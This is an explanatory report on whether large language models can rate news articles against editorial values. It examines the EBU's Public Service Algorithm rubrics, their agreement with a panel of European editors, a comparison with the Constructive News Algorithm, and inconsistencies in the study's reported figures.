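# Using large language models to rate news articles against editorial values: agreement with expert editors as a feasibility test

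## What is being tested, and what would count as success?

An editorial value is a quality that a news organisation wants to favour when selecting stories, such as in-depth analysis or attention to communities that rarely make the news. Some news organisations receive more stories than their editors can read, so they now use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to score incoming stories on such values. To check the scores, researchers usually ask experienced editors to rate the same articles and then measure how closely the two sets of ratings agree.

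The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, compared eight language models' ratings of 30 articles with those of a panel of European editors (Mel and Noir, 2025). The study, *Public Service Algorithm*, is named after the system it was meant to support. The Public Service Algorithm (PSA) uses a language model to score each story from 0 to 5 on four values: cross-border relevance, diversity, in-depth analysis, and a forward-looking approach to problems.

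### A European Perspective

The 30 articles came from A European Perspective, an online news exchange that the EBU launched in 2021 and the European Union helps to fund. Broadcasters add their stories to a shared database, and editors in other countries choose which ones to translate and republish. EBU's *A European Perspective* (2024) lists France Télévisions, Spain's RTVE, Bayerischer Rundfunk in Germany, Swedish Radio and Ukraine's Suspilne among the partners. Papadopoulos (2026), in *Strengthening European Public Service Media in the Era of AI*, counts 22 participating organisations and partners in 18 countries.

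A well-chosen story can reach a second audience when other members republish it. In *Innovation in Digital News*, Jiménez and López Garrido describe an RTVE story from January 2024 that drew 4,057 page views at home and another 4,064 after it was republished.

The difficulty is finding such stories. Mel and Noir put the intake at an average of 2,000 new stories a day. A year later Papadopoulos gives a figure of over 3,000, which matches the 3,000 daily items that Noir (2025), in *EBU Neo*, reports for the EBU's news hub. Reading 3,000 stories at two minutes each would take 100 hours, and they arrive in many languages. Editors were selecting about 40 a day in 2024. They don't use stories they haven't read, so any tool that decides which stories they open strongly affects what they publish.

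### Ranking by values and ranking by clicks

The exchange's members are mostly public service media. The European Media Freedom Act defines a public service media provider as one that has a public service remit under national law and receives national public funding to fulfil it. In the EBU's 2012 declaration, *Empowering Society*, these organisations committed to universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation, and to working "beyond the profit motive". The PSA's four values are narrower because a rater must be able to apply them to a single article.

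Much automated news ranking starts from reader behaviour instead. At the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten, editors place the first four stories on the front page by hand, and a formula orders most of the rest. Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, give the weights for the version without personalisation:

score = 0.50 × popularity + 0.25 × recency + 0.25 × click-through performance

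Each component runs from 0 to 100. Popularity reflects the number of recent clicks, and click-through performance reflects the share of readers who opened the story after seeing it on the front page. Three quarters of the score therefore depends on clicks. The journalists' judgement affects the score through the recency component, which includes a news value they set at publication.

Clicks depend on much besides an article's content. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed thousands of randomised trials in which the website Upworthy showed readers different headlines for the same story. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. Placement matters more. In the experiment behind *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), moving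 an article from the bottom of a list to the top more than doubled its chance of a click, and showing the highest "like" counts instead of the lowest roughly tripled it. A ranking system that learns from clicks therefore learns partly from its own earlier placements.

A system can compute a value-based score from an article's text before any reader has seen the story. YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)* presents such scores as an alternative to promoting stories for their "click-worthy potential". But public broadcasters cannot ignore their audiences. For *Public service algorithms*, Iordache, Martin and Johnson (2025) interviewed staff at the BBC and the Flemish broadcaster VRT about recommendations on their video services. VRT's contract with the Flemish government requires it to broaden its viewers' tastes, and one of its market research advisers remarked that a commercial company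 could simply offer people more of the same.

### How a language model rates an article

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Further training makes it follow written instructions. For the PSA, the prompt (the text a user gives the model) contains a description of one editorial value, guidance on awarding points, and the article. The model returns a short justification, then a score. Mel and Noir chose this order because models generally answer better when they reason before giving a score. The same prompt can produce a different score on another run.

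Mel and Noir used the models "zero-shot", meaning that the prompts contained no sample articles with editors' scores and nobody had trained the models on such scores. The prompts did include short illustrations, such as a sentence attributing a fact to a named ministry.

The older approach is to train a model on rated examples. YEP News, the exchange's public website, also uses a Constructive News Algorithm, whose developers trained it on thousands of articles rated by journalism experts and report an accuracy of about 88%. Collecting that many ratings is slow, and a new definition of the value may mean collecting them again. With a zero-shot model, an editor can change the definition of "diversity" by rewriting a paragraph. But the model has not been fitted to editors' ratings, so it may not apply that paragraph as they would. Comparing its ratings with theirs is a way to find out how much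 the two differ.

### What a feasibility test is for

*Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials* (Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard definition, developed through a survey of trial specialists and an expert meeting. A feasibility study "asks whether something can be done", whether to go ahead with it, and if so how. A pilot study addresses the same questions by running the future study, or part of it, on a smaller scale. The definition comes from medical research, where the larger study that follows is a randomised trial of a treatment.

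A feasibility test for news should show whether a model can return usable scores that bear some relation to editors' scores, whether that relation is close enough to justify a full trial in newsrooms, and which model and wording of the values that trial should use. Mel and Noir describe a similar aim, assessing the feasibility of "augmenting manual curation processes", where curation means choosing which stories to show and in what order. The EBU also planned to test the idea before expanding it. Its 2024 timetable, as listed by Jiménez and López Garrido, had two rounds of a proof of concept in April and May, followed in June by validation with human experts and a possible expansion if the concept had worked.

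Feasibility studies commonly set their criteria for success in advance, as *Evaluating the Feasibility of Technology-Based Interventions in Disability and Rehabilitation* notes. The EBU study is weaker here because Mel and Noir chose their measures of agreement but set no level that a model had to reach. A workable criterion might have been that a model should agree with the panel at least as well as a typical editor does, and clearly better than random scoring would. Without such a threshold, a wide range of results could be called "promising", the word Mel and Noir use for theirs.

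### Resemblance, replacement and benefit to readers

A good result in such a test can lead people to conclusions that need other evidence. Mel and Noir draw such a conclusion in their abstract when they claim that alignment between models and editors on 30 articles demonstrates the potential to "automate value-driven curation at scale". This involves at least three separate claims, and each could be true even if the next is false.

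The most modest claim is that a model's scores resemble editors' scores. A rating comparison tests this directly. Mel and Noir report that the best models' favourite articles largely overlapped with the editors', which is evidence of resemblance.

A stronger claim is that the model can replace an editor. Editors disagree with one another, so a fair test should measure whether swapping one of them for the model would make the panel's verdicts noticeably less reliable. A rating comparison can supply the data for this if enough editors rate enough articles. But editors also make judgements that a score for a single article can't capture. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) had a language model search trade press articles for story leads. The model read one article at a time, so it could not notice when two articles covered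 the same thing, and a sample of 20 leads contained four duplicates. A reporter reading the same articles in sequence would probably have spotted them.

The most important claim for a public broadcaster is that readers get better news. Comparing ratings cannot establish this, because no readers take part. It would require a trial more like the one Holzleitner and colleagues ran at Aftenposten. Over 34 days, they randomly divided about 58,000 subscribers between the existing formula and a version in which each reader's past behaviour determined 20% of the score. The two groups clicked about equally often (339,000 times with personalisation and 336,000 without), but fewer stories appeared on the personalised group's screens (563,000 against 641,000). That group also read a wider variety of articles. The trial's design would transfer to the PSA, but its result does not, because the trial concerned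 personal taste rather than editorial values.

Better scores may not automatically lead to better-informed readers. Meese and Herbertson (2025), in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders*, cite an experiment with recommenders that varied writing style and the presence of minority voices. Some versions had little effect on users, who showed limited interest in the more extreme ones. Mel and Noir leave readers' responses to future research.

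### Replacing editors and helping them

How closely a model must agree with editors depends on what it is used for. Public broadcasters mostly describe its role as assistance. Papadopoulos, who sits on the EBU's executive board, writes that technology should reinforce human roles and not replace them. Broadcasters also have a legal reason to be careful, because the European Media Freedom Act defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection and organisation of content and places that responsibility on the media provider. A broadcaster that uses a model to sort its content is therefore still responsible for the result.

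A model can assist editors in several ways, each with different weaknesses. It can suggest a score for an editor to correct. The PSA works partly this way, since editors can inspect the reasons for a score and adjust it, but busy editors may simply accept the scores they are shown. The model can also give a second opinion after the editor has judged the story, and the editor can reread the story if the two scores differ widely. This protects the editor's independence but doesn't reduce reading time, which was the original problem.

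A first filter saves time. Mel and Noir expect editors to use PSA scores as a threshold for selecting content, and YEP News describes a test in which the PSA preselects stories for its site from the thousands that arrive each day. Suppose editors see only stories that score 3 or more. The model helps them choose among those stories, but it in effect replaces them for the rest, because no person looks at what it has discarded. The worst error for a filter is a low score for a story that editors would have valued, and nobody will notice it unless someone samples the rejected stories.

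Modest agreement can be enough for a tool that only flags items for a journalist. In the trial by Hagar and colleagues, the model's rating of a lead exactly matched the reporter's only about a quarter of the time. Yet it found three leads that were new to the reporter and that both the model and the reporter rated highly, and each daily run cost roughly 15 cents. The same level of agreement would be a poor basis for letting the model choose stories alone. The PSA's role is not settled. In May 2026, a session described in EBU's *Shaping AI in Public Service Media* (2026) was still introducing members to the idea, alongside other experiments.

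### Why there is no answer key

No later event will show that an article deserved a 4 rather than a 2 for an editorial value such as diversity. By contrast, researchers can test a program that reads X-rays against biopsies, which show whether a tumour was there.

Journalism practitioners do not share a single meaning for these words either. *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports on a workshop where practitioners readily used journalistic values to judge AI tools, but the weight they gave each value changed with the task and the people it served. Some participants thought that even accuracy, which mattered greatly to news organisations for legal and ethical reasons, might matter less to certain audiences for local news.

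Researchers measure agreement rather than accuracy. They use the average of several editors' scores for each article, the panel mean, as the reference. Mel and Noir describe this reference as a variable consensus "rather than a perfectly stable and universally agreed-upon truth". A model whose scores differ from the panel mean may have misread the article, or it may have applied the written definition more literally than the editors did. Researchers cannot tell which from the scores alone.

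The choice of editors as judges is also open to dispute. Meese and Herbertson plan to ask the public instead, through a nationally representative survey in which Australians rate news articles for personal and public interest. They point to the Dutch public broadcaster NPO, which polls thousands of people daily on the public value of programmes they have watched. A model that agrees closely with editors could still agree poorly with the public. Editors' judgement is a sensible starting point for a tool meant to help them, but agreement with it shows only that the model has learned one profession's standard.

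Parts of that standard do have right answers. Under the EBU's guidance for in-depth analysis, an article gets one point for naming at least two sources, which any reader can check. It gets another point for "broader insights", which the rater has to judge.

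## How is an editorial value turned into a score?

The EBU's guidance lists five features for each editorial value. A rater gives one point for each feature present, and the total is the article's score on that value. Mel and Noir describe the editors' scale as 1 to 5, but their results include many zeros, the score an article with none of the features would get.

A steering committee made up mostly of senior editors first wrote the four criteria in 2022 to help colleagues select stories for the exchange. The EBU set out in early 2024 to translate its values into "digital parameters", according to the timetable that Jiménez and López Garrido presented. Each criterion now has its five features, a one-sentence definition, a short guide for editors and a longer guide for models.

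| Value | Definition in brief | One point for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Expert, fact-based analysis of important issues or events | Verifiable facts; essential details; an expert voice; at least two named sources; broader insights |
| Diversity | Under-reported communities, new voices and perspectives | Focus on an ethnic or linguistic minority; focus on a disadvantaged age group or a disability; focus on a gender or sexual minority; a personal view or testimony; details of vulnerability or of the impact on the community |
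| Cross-border relevance | A universal aspect that matters to a wider European audience | Human rights, democracy or the rule of law; detailed explanation of a social or political challenge; a local, regional or national response to a global issue; impact on people across Europe; original reporting |
| Forward-looking | Innovative and constructive approaches to universal problems | How those involved will engage with the issue; details of a constructive approach; details of an innovative response to a listed challenge, such as climate change or inflation; a way to improve everyday life; sufficient background |

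### Scoring one article

Take an invented article from a Swedish broadcaster about the Sami, an indigenous people of northern Europe. A municipality in the far north cannot find a teacher for its Sami-language classes, so the lessons have stopped. A mother says that her son has begun to answer his grandmother in Swedish. A named university linguist explains why children who lose their lessons at this age seldom become fluent, and the municipality's head of education gives the number of pupils affected. The article carries the reporter's byline. Here is its score for diversity:

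| Feature | Evidence in the article | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic or linguistic minority | The Sami are both | 1 |
| Disadvantaged age group or disability | The pupils lose out because of their language, not their age | 0 |
| Gender or sexual minority | None | 0 |
| Personal view or testimony | The mother's account | 1 |
| Vulnerability or impact | The linguist's explanation | 1 |
| **Total** | | **3** |

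The article gets 3, and the two missing points depend on whom the story is about. Better reporting would not raise the score, even if the reporter spent a month in the town and interviewed twenty families. A generous rater might count schoolchildren as a disadvantaged age group and give it 4. A score of 5 would require a different subject, such as the care of elderly gay Sami people.

Articles about groups missing from the list in the models' guide score lower. A long report on homeless people in Lisbon, told largely in their own words, would earn a point for testimony and perhaps another for explaining their vulnerability. The second point is doubtful because the guide gives age, gender, sexual orientation, race, ethnicity and disability as the reasons a group may be disadvantaged, but not poverty. The editors' guide mentions only "under-reported communities or groups", so an editor could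 reasonably consider the Lisbon report an excellent example.

The Sami article does better on in-depth analysis, where it gets all five points. It has sourced figures, the essential details, a named expert, more than two named sources, and an explanation of the effect on families, which counts as a broader insight under the models' guide. On the forward-looking value, it would get one point for its background information, even though it offers no solution. It might get none, because the models' guide excludes stories "considered negative or repetitive". It is unclear from the wording whether such a story loses one point or all of them.

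The justification that precedes the model's score should list the three diversity features it found in the Sami article and the two it did not, so that an editor who disagrees knows which point to dispute. Mel and Noir also planned to use the justifications to improve later versions of the prompts. However, a justification may not reflect how the model actually arrived at its score.

### What adding up points does to a value

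In symbols, the score on one value is

score = f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅

where each f is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. There are 32 possible combinations of features but only six possible scores. Ten different combinations give a 3, and two articles that both score 3 may have just one feature in common. Mel and Noir report the editors' scores for each value and not for each feature, so an editor and a model could also agree on a 3 for different reasons.

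Every feature has the same weight and none is essential, which matters most for in-depth analysis. According to the editors' guide, depth depends on whether an article conveys "new and broader insights", not on its length. Yet an article without any insight can score 4. Three of the other features concern sourcing, and they overlap. A report that attributes a figure to a named official and quotes a named economist can have all three. A competent but routine news report could therefore score only one point less than an excellent analysis.

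Some points also have little to do with the value they count towards. A new EU migration law might affect everyone in Europe, but under the models' guide a news agency's report on it cannot get the point for original reporting, so it can score at most 4 on cross-border relevance. For diversity, the models' guide counts any opinion quoted directly or indirectly from someone other than the author as a personal view. Read literally, that would give a point to a business story that quotes the opinion of a bank's chief executive.

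An editor who judged the article as a whole could ignore such accidents. Researchers who study essay marking call a single overall judgement "holistic" and a set of separate ones "analytic". *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) cites work by Tate and colleagues in which giving an overall score was harder for a language model than scoring separate criteria, but easier for a human rater. If the same holds for news, the PSA's lists suit the models better than the editors.

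In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), models agreed most closely with human markers when giving each essay one overall score. On a collection that required scores for six separate traits, the best model reached an agreement of only 0.321, where 1 is perfect. Models did better with separate traits on another collection, so the type of text and the choice of traits matter too.

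Making each feature a yes-or-no question has firmer support. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared people's and models' verdicts on reports written by AI research tools. Agreement was about 20 percentage points higher when raters could only say whether a report met a criterion than when they could also award partial credit. Raters would probably agree more easily on whether an article includes testimony than on whether it deserves a 2 or a 3 for diversity. But they could agree on every feature and still produce a total that editors would not recognise as a measure of diversity. The EBU could check this by asking some editors for an overall judgement before they award points, then comparing the two.

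A more cautious way to combine features is to rank one article above another only if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used it for essays to avoid assuming how much one quality should count against another. Suppose a second article concerns disabled lesbian women but includes no testimony and doesn't explain their situation, so it scores 2 for diversity, below the Sami article's 3. Under Pareto dominance, neither article ranks above the other, since each has features the other lacks. This is arguably more honest, but it leaves an editor with many stories in no particular order, and Huynh and colleagues found that such conservative methods tended to lower agreement between people and models.

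### Two guides for the same value

Editors and models worked from different versions of the guide. Mel and Noir kept the editors' version short because people use it in busy newsrooms and experienced journalists can apply their own judgement. Models read long texts quickly but lack that background, so their version has more explanations and examples. Mel and Noir say the longer version extends the criteria faithfully without reinterpreting them.

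Many of the additions fit that description. The models' guide explains that a factual claim needs a source and that an expert should appear with a name and a title or institution. An experienced editor hardly needs to read this. Other changes could alter a score:

- For in-depth analysis, a specialist journalist can count as the expert voice. The models' guide accepts this only if the article has a byline, and it excludes bylines that name only an agency such as Reuters or the Associated Press. The same exclusion applies to original reporting under cross-border relevance. The editors' guide has no such rule.
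- The editors' guide asks for "new and broader insights". The models' guide asks for "broader insights".
- Forward-looking stories should be "inspiring" in the editors' guide. The word is missing from the models' guide, which asks instead for specific details of how people will tackle a problem.
- The models' guide names communities that count as minorities for diversity, including the Roma, the Basques, Russian speakers in the Baltic states and Italian speakers in Switzerland. A Swiss editor might not think of Italian speakers, who have their own public broadcaster, as under-reported.

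Suppose a Reuters correspondent who has covered central banks for twenty years writes an analysis of interest rates that is credited only to the agency. An editor who recognises the agency's expertise may give the article the point for an expert voice, but a model that follows its guide can give it only if the article quotes another expert.

Unlike the models, the editors also attended a briefing on the goals, scale and procedure before rating. Mel and Noir acknowledge that translating descriptions written for people into instructions for models remains a challenge for future research.

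Giving the two groups different instructions can still make sense if the aim is similar scores. Huynh and colleagues tested this on essays that people had already marked, giving two models either the original marking guide or an edited one with added context and three sample essays. They measured agreement by how often a model and the human markers put pairs of essays in the same order, on a scale where 1 means the same order throughout and 0 means no relation. For one set of essays, the edited guide raised GPT-4o's agreement on organisation from 0.497 to 0.544 but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.547 to 0.529. Llama's agreement on word choice also fell, from 0.547 to 0.507.

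A more detailed guide may therefore help one model and hinder another, and Mel and Noir used the same guide for all eight models. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* gives another reason for doubt, reporting that detailed guidelines helped models give a single overall score but that short lists of keywords usually worked better for separate traits. The PSA falls between the two, since the model gives one score per value but builds it from five features.

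Mel and Noir gave each value its own prompt, an approach that has some support. When Huynh and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each trait separately, it agreed more closely with the human markers on four of five traits in the same set of essays, though most of the differences were small.

The EBU could test how much the wording matters for news by having the models score the 30 articles again with the editors' guide and having a few editors use the models' guide. Mel and Noir do not report such a comparison, so it is unknown how much of the difference between editors' and models' scores comes from the instructions.

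### What the text of one article does not reveal

Even if the missing word "new" were added, the model would have difficulty judging whether an insight is new, because that depends on what other journalists have already written and the model is given only one article.

The same is true of "under-reported", the central idea in the definition of diversity. If the Sami article appeared in a week when ten broadcasters had already covered Sami schools, an editor who had followed the news might decide that the subject no longer needed a boost. The model would still give the article 3, because its text would be the same. The five features measure whether a community is on a list rather than whether it has had too little coverage. The list is a reasonable guess about who usually gets too little attention, but it doesn't account for a listed community that has dominated the headlines for months, or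 an unlisted fishing village that no reporter has visited in years.

Swedish Radio, which started the PSA project with France Télévisions, has editors rate each of its own stories before publication. According to Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, they rate how big the news is, how long it will stay relevant and how well it meets public service values. One of those values is closeness to the audience in "areas and communities rarely covered", which staff call blank spots. Local news desks do the rating because they know their own region and, presumably, what the station has neglected there. But Zachrison reports that they rated most stories "standard", which left the algorithm with too little variation to rank them well.

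Several other parts of the PSA's guides depend on information outside the article. In-depth stories should rank higher if they analyse the current lead stories, but a model trained on older text may lack information about what those stories are. A byline shows who signed an article, but not whether that person did the reporting or rewrote a press release. A model can detect that a figure is attributed to a source, but it cannot check from the text whether the source gave that figure.

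Diversity can also describe a whole selection of stories. In EBU's *Public Service Values, Editorial Principles and Guidelines* (2014), the 2012 value of diversity covers a broadcaster's genres, the views it expresses and the people who work there. The same booklet allows a broadcaster to achieve impartiality over a longer period of reporting, so one item need not include every relevant opinion. The models' guide refers to these EBU values when it defines the audience, but the PSA scores one story at a time. An editor who filled a page with the five stories that scored highest on diversity might end up with five articles about the same minority. European Perspective's *Aggregator Editorial Framework* (2024), written for the exchange's public website, treats variety as something readers get from seeing many sources and countries side by side.

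The EBU could supply some of the missing information from the exchange's database, which holds millions of articles. It could count how many stories about a community its members published in the past month and give the model that number along with the article. "Under-reported" would then have close to its ordinary meaning, at least within the exchange. The count would still leave out commercial newspapers and local radio, and someone would have to decide how many stories are enough.

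### Learning a value from rated articles

The Constructive News Algorithm, which YEP News uses alongside the PSA, works without a list of features. The Constructive Institute, a Danish organisation that promotes journalism focused on solutions, nuance and democratic debate, developed it. According to *Constructive News Algorithm*, the institute's Fellows, journalists trained in this approach, read more than 3,000 stories from 28 media organisations and rated each from 1 to 5 by intuition rather than objective criteria. The developers labelled stories rated 4 or 5 "constructive" and the rest "not constructive".

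The developers then trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google, to reproduce the labels. Before training, they replaced the names of people, companies and places with neutral substitutes. Otherwise the model might have learned to mark down any story that mentioned a politician who was in a scandal when they collected the articles.

The developers used 80% of the stories for training and the other 20%, roughly 600, for testing. The algorithm gave the same label as the experts for 88% of the test stories. According to the institute, two Fellows reading the same article agreed about as often. So "accuracy" again means agreement with experts, here a mostly Danish group with similar training. The algorithm isn't suited to interviews, obituaries or sports stories, which the developers left out.

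The 88% figure is hard to judge because the institute does not report how many of the test stories were constructive. If 12% were, a program that labelled every story "not constructive" would also be right 88% of the time, without finding a single constructive one. Constructive Institute's *Constructive News Mirror* (2024), a sample of the reports the institute offers to newsrooms, shows constructive stories making up 12.5% of output in December and about 21% in May, though these are demonstration figures, not measurements. With those shares, the same program would score 87.5% and about 79%. The developers may have tested on a more even mix, in which case 88% would be a much better result.

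The kind of error also matters. Suppose 120 of 600 test stories were constructive and the algorithm was 88% accurate, so it made 72 mistakes. If all 72 were constructive stories it missed, it found only 48 of the 120. If all were false alarms, it found all 120 but added 72 others for editors to reject. Editors looking for constructive stories could work with the second version, but the first would miss most of them.

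*Identifying Features of Constructive Journalism in News Articles* (2025) suggests that the task does not require a model that understands much of the text. It reports 81.25% accuracy for BERT, 87.5% for a simpler method that used only information about the articles, such as a publication's metadata, and 89.58% for another simple method based on the articles' words. All three percentages fit a test set of 48 articles, in which case the two simpler methods differed by a single article.

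Unlike a rubric, the experts' intuitive ratings may reflect qualities that nobody has managed to write down, such as tone, and a model trained on enough examples can pick up some of them. But an editor who disagrees with a label has no rule to challenge. The institute's developers use tools that show which elements of a text influenced a decision. These help them find mistakes but don't define constructive news.

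The two systems overlap on one value, since forward-looking stories in the PSA should also take a constructive approach to problems. The EBU could run both on the same articles and have editors read those where the results differ. Stories that the Constructive News Algorithm picks out but the PSA scores 0 or 1 would be a good place to look for qualities the five features miss.

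## What did the comparison with European editors find?

Mel and Noir tested the four rubrics on 30 articles picked at random from the exchange and translated into English. The best two models each had four of their five top-rated articles in common with the editors' top five. How well any model did on a single value, such as diversity, is harder to judge.

### The editors and the models

The EBU invited 30 experienced editors from its member broadcasters, and 27 took part. Each was meant to give 120 scores, one for every article on each of the four values. The editors completed 68.9% of the scores. Each article received about 21 scores on each value if that percentage refers to everyone invited, or about 19 if it refers to the 27 who took part.

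One editor's score has little effect on an average over that many people. If 19 editors give an article an average of 2 and a twentieth gives it 5, the panel mean rises only to 2.15. But some editors rated far more articles than others. A few rated nearly all of them, while one rated four, another rated three, and one gave only one rating. Editors also differed in how generously they scored, with one editor's diversity scores averaging 3.2 and another's 0.18. An article that several generous editors skipped would therefore have a lower mean for reasons unrelated to its content.

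The eight models, all from 2024, were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large and Mistral NeMo from the French company Mistral AI, Alibaba's Qwen 72B, Cohere's Command R+, and Microsoft's WizardLM 2. Labels such as 70B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each prompt covered one article and one value, so scoring the whole set once took 120 prompts per model.

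### Many scores of zero

Editors gave a great many zeros, and so did most of the models.

| Value | Zeros among editors' scores | Models' scores compared with editors' |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 55.1% | Often lower; Llama 3 and Command R+ gave even more zeros |
| Forward-looking | 46.7% | Mixed, with some models consistently lower |
| Cross-border relevance | 38.7% | Some models more generous, others stricter; Mistral NeMo's spread of scores was the most similar |
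| In-depth analysis | Fewer; most scores between 1 and 3 | Closest overall; Qwen and WizardLM 2 were the most generous models |

A random sample of news should produce many low scores for diversity, because three of the five points require a focus on a particular kind of community. An ordinary report on a budget or a storm has no such focus.

Scores of exactly 0 are more surprising. Read literally, the models' guide gives a diversity point for any quoted opinion, which most news reports contain, and a forward-looking point for sufficient background. If the models had added up points, few articles should have scored 0 on either value. They seem instead to have first checked whether a story was about an under-reported community, and given 0 if it wasn't. The editors apparently did much the same. This is a sensible reading of the definition, but it departs from the point-by-point method in the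 guidance.

It also makes some of the agreement easy to achieve. A model and an editor who both give 0 to a story about interest rates have agreed that it is not about the Roma or the Sami, which any competent reader can see. That is little evidence of whether they would agree on how well another story represents a minority. Articles that do concern such communities are a better test, but a random sample of 30 may contain only a few of them.

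Command R+ was the strictest model on most values. Its scores averaged 0.54 for diversity and 0.14 for forward-looking. The forward-looking average amounts to about four points across the whole set, so at most about four articles can have scored above 0, and the rest tied at 0. A newsroom could not use the forward-looking scores to find the more constructive stories among the tied articles.

### How closely models matched editors on each value

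Mel and Noir used charts to compare each model's score for an article with the spread of the editors' scores. From these charts, they judged that models came closest to editors on in-depth analysis, especially for long or investigative articles. Models sometimes overrated short or simply structured articles, which may be partly due to the rubric's emphasis on sourcing.

Models tended to score articles lower on diversity than editors did. Mel and Noir suggest that models miss signs of diversity that the text only implies. That is plausible, but the lower scores could also come from the models' narrower guide, which leaves out some groups, such as homeless people, that an editor might count.

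The same uncertainty affects the forward-looking scores. Mel and Noir think models have trouble recognising a focus on the future unless an article states it openly. But the two guides also differ here, so an article about a village that hopes to reopen its school might inspire an editor and still lack the details a model was told to look for.

Mel and Noir's account of cross-border relevance is harder to follow. They say this value shows the largest differences between models and editors when discussing how often each score occurred, but when discussing individual articles, they say models did relatively well on it and were generally close to the editors' typical score. Both could be true if most models were roughly right about most articles and a few models were far too generous or too strict. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't report a correlation between any model's scores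 and the editors' for any of the four values.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Averages and counts of zeros can't replace it. Here are some invented diversity scores for five articles:

| | Article A | Article B | Article C | Article D | Article E | Average | Correlation with editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors' mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.4 | |
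| Model X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Model Y | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.64 |

Both models are stricter than the editors, and both give three 0s, one 1 and one 3. But Model X ranks the articles in nearly the same order as the editors, while Model Y gives its highest score to an article in which the editors saw no diversity. An editor could use Model X by lowering the score needed to select a story, but no threshold would make Model Y useful.

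The charts of individual articles would be enough to identify a model as bad as Model Y, but they are less helpful for deciding whether GPT-4o or Qwen was better on diversity, or whether either was good enough. The EBU could settle this without collecting new data, because Mel and Noir describe a dataset that contains both the editors' and the models' ratings.

### The five highest-rated articles

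For the study's main result, Mel and Noir averaged the editors' scores for each article, ranked the articles, and compared the top five with each model's top five. In this table, bold marks the articles in a model's top five that were also in the editors' top five.

| Rater | Top five articles, in order | Shared with editors |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | 5, 24, 12, 3, 1 | |
| Qwen 72B | **24**, **3**, **12**, **5**, 29 | 4 |
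| Mistral NeMo | **3**, **5**, **12**, **24**, 28 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | **5**, **3**, **24**, 19, 28 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | **5**, 28, **24**, **3**, 29 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | **3**, **24**, 28, 4, **5** | 3 |
| Command R+ | **5**, **24**, 19, 21, 18 | 2 |
| Mistral Large | 25, 4, 28, **24**, **3** | 2 |
| WizardLM 2 | **3**, 8, 28, 4, **1** | 2 |

The overlap averaged 2.9 articles out of five, whereas random picks would average fewer than one. So the models' ratings as a group clearly reflected something that the editors valued.

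The table is a poor guide to which model is best. Mistral NeMo beat GPT-4o and both Llama models by only one article. All four chose articles 3, 5, 24 and 28, but Mistral NeMo's remaining choice, article 12, was on the editors' list, while the other models' remaining choices were not. With eight models in the test, one or two were also likely to do better than the rest partly by luck, and a different set of 30 articles might have put other models in front.

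Six of the eight models put article 28 in their top five, but the editors did not. Only Qwen and Mistral NeMo chose article 12, which the editors ranked third. A vote among the models would have selected articles 3, 4, 5, 24 and 28, only three of which were among the editors' choices. The vote would not have matched the editors' list better than the best single models did, because many models differed from it in the same way. Comparing articles 12 and 28 might show what the models rate more highly than editors do, or the reverse.

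### One average for four values

Each list combines all four values, so similar lists do not show that the model and the editors agree on any one value. Suppose editors give an article 4 for in-depth analysis, 3 for cross-border relevance, 1 for forward-looking and 0 for diversity. A model could score the same article 0, 1, 3 and 4 on those values and reach the same average of 2, despite disagreeing with the editors on every value.

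For the same reason, an article can reach the top five with a 0 for diversity. Mel and Noir conclude that models and editors agreed particularly on articles that ranked high "across multiple PSM criteria" (PSM is public service media). The lists alone cannot confirm this, since very high scores on two values can make up for low scores on the others. An editor looking for stories about minorities would need a separate top five for diversity. The EBU's system gives each story four scores, so four separate lists would also have been closer to how editors are meant to use it.

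Averaging also makes a model's fifth place rather unreliable. A model gives whole-number scores on four values, so its averages move in steps of 0.25. With so many low scores, many of the 30 articles must share the same few averages, and a tie around fifth place is quite likely. The published lists don't include averages, so readers can't tell whether a model's fifth article scored clearly higher than its sixth. The editors' averages move in much finer steps because each combines scores from about 20 people.

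Because a model's scores vary from run to run, chance can also change its top five. One extra point on one value would raise an article's average by 0.25, which could be enough to move it onto the list. Mel and Noir acknowledge this variation but do not report how often a model repeated its own scores. They could measure it by running each model ten times on the same articles, using 1,200 prompts per model, and counting how often each article reached the top five. If article 12 appeared in Mistral NeMo's list in only six of the ten runs, the model's average overlap with the editors would be between three and four articles.

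### Figures that do not add up

Several numbers in the study conflict with one another, though the consequences are mostly small.

Mel and Noir report a 75% overlap with the editors for Qwen and Mistral NeMo, but their lists show four shared articles out of five, which is 80%. An overlap of 75% is impossible with lists of five, because each article counts for 20%. The error slightly understates the best result but does not change the order of the models, since the figures for the other six match their lists.

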